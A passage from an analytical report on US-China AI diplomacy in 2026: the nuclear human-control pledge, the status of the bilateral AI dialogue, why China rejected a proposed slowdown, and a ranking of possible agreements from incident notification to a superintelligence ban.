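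Xi made a narrower but firmer commitment with President Biden in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a written statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said so before. Like the incident channel, the pledge applied equally to both countries and required neither to admit inspectors.

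China could have put the broader rule in writing in 2026 but did not. One possible reason is that Bessent turned a general exchange about human control into a more definite agreement than Xi intended. Another is that a written rule would interfere with both countries' military plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The United States has similar plans. On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

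### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments count at least one meeting of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry described the September talks between He and Bessent as the first dialogue on AI, and both governments refer in their lists to the "next" exchange. But The Express Tribune reported that the first talks would be in November. In October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman about the date of the first meeting, and she referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

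The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next meeting for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it in a caption as due that month. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. It may have taken place quietly or been postponed by a few weeks, and a short delay would mean little after a two-year gap. The only session either government has publicly described was part of a day of trade talks.

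According to United Daily News, officials were also preparing the November meeting within the trade negotiations. This brings AI to the attention of senior officials in both capitals. It also lets Beijing ask for chips or lower tariffs in return for promises about AI, but a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Two explanations of China's refusal

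China's hostility to Amodei's proposal has two plausible explanations. Beijing may oppose any slowdown, because it wants to catch up and does not think the danger is urgent. Or it may oppose only a slowdown that would preserve the American lead.

China's response to an offer that was fair to both countries would help show which explanation is right. Beijing would at least negotiate if it opposes only unfair terms, but if it opposes any slowdown, it would refuse a halt even if inspectors checked American laboratories as closely as Chinese ones. No government has proposed an equal, verified halt, and Trump has rejected both the slowdown and the openness it would need. The detailed treaty drafts come from private researchers who cannot commit any government. China's refusal of Amodei's proposal does not help decide between the explanations, because both predict it.

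The reasons Chinese commentators gave fit the second explanation better. Xin objected to locking in an advantage, and China Daily objected to rules drafted without China. But a government that opposed every slowdown would probably use the same arguments in public, since complaining of unfairness sounds better than admitting it wants to race.

China's silence about a halt is more informative. Beijing has proposed a governance initiative, a cooperation organisation and a larger role for the UN. A government that wanted a halt on equal terms could propose one too, and would embarrass Washington if Trump refused. The Soviet Union did something similar in 1946, when it answered the Baruch Plan with its own proposal to prohibit atomic weapons.

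The lack of a public Chinese proposal for an equal halt counts somewhat against the view that China objects only to the terms. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and that a China open to an equal halt had a 30% chance of publicly proposing one by now, while a China opposed to any slowdown had no chance of doing so. The lack of a proposal would then lower the probability that China is open to a halt from 50% to about 41% (0.35 / 0.85). The shift is small because even a China open to a halt could have reasons not to propose one. A proposal would invite questions about inspections in China and might alarm the companies that Beijing is urging to catch up. Officials who think superintelligence is remote may not have considered a halt.

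An equal halt is also hard to define. If both countries stopped their largest training runs on the same day, American companies would keep their lead in models and computing power. The obligation would be equal, but it would lock in existing advantages in the way Xin described. So China might refuse it even if it objected only to unfair terms.

A better test of whether China opposes restraint of any kind would be a shared limit that both countries are still below, such as a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. China could keep catching up until it reached the limit, so it would have much less reason to call the ban unfair than to call a pause at today's frontier unfair. Refusing the ban would therefore be much stronger evidence than refusing a pause.

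### Which agreements the record supports

The six kinds of agreement below are ordered by how much support each has in what the two governments have said and done, not by how useful each would be.

| Agreement | China's record | The United States' record |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Accepted in writing, September 2026 | Proposed it, then accepted it in writing |
| Limits on military use | Accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024; spoke only generally of human control in 2026 | Accepted the same nuclear pledge; announced a broader rule on television |
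| Testing standards | No official proposal; state-linked commentary wants common definitions of risk | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
| Shared safety research | General calls for cooperation | Trump does not want to "open it up" |
| Capability limits | Foreign ministry and state media attacked Amodei's version | Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown |
| Ban on superintelligence | No proposal | No proposal from the administration |

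The nuclear pledge is the only reason military limits rank second. On its own, the broader rule Bessent described would rank below testing standards, because nobody has defined it or written it down.

Testing standards rank above shared research because they are already a likely topic for the talks. Officials could compare how they test models without revealing how their companies build them. They could also go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in Caixin on 24 November, the law professor Gilad Abiri suggests this as the next topic. Such requirements would bind companies in both countries, but they would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model and keeping it in-house.

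Shared research has influential supporters in both countries, but it requires more openness than Trump has been willing to allow. Laboratories would have to reveal how their models fail, and China, which is behind, would probably learn more. Beijing has less reason than Washington to refuse, so the American position looks like the larger obstacle.

The record shows no official support for capability limits or a ban. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some American politicians disagree with the administration. In November, just after the Democrats won control of both chambers, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, and a law that bound only American companies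 would not give China a proposal to respond to.

Capability limits rank above a ban only because officials have at least discussed slowing down. China might find a ban easier to accept, since it would leave Alibaba, Zhipu and their competitors room to grow. The two presidents could start with a one-sentence declaration, like the one on nuclear weapons in 2024, that neither country will build AI that people cannot control. China's leaders could sign it without contradicting anything they have said in public. But the declaration would not stop a secret project without inspections, and unless it defined control, each government could decide for itself whether its systems complied.
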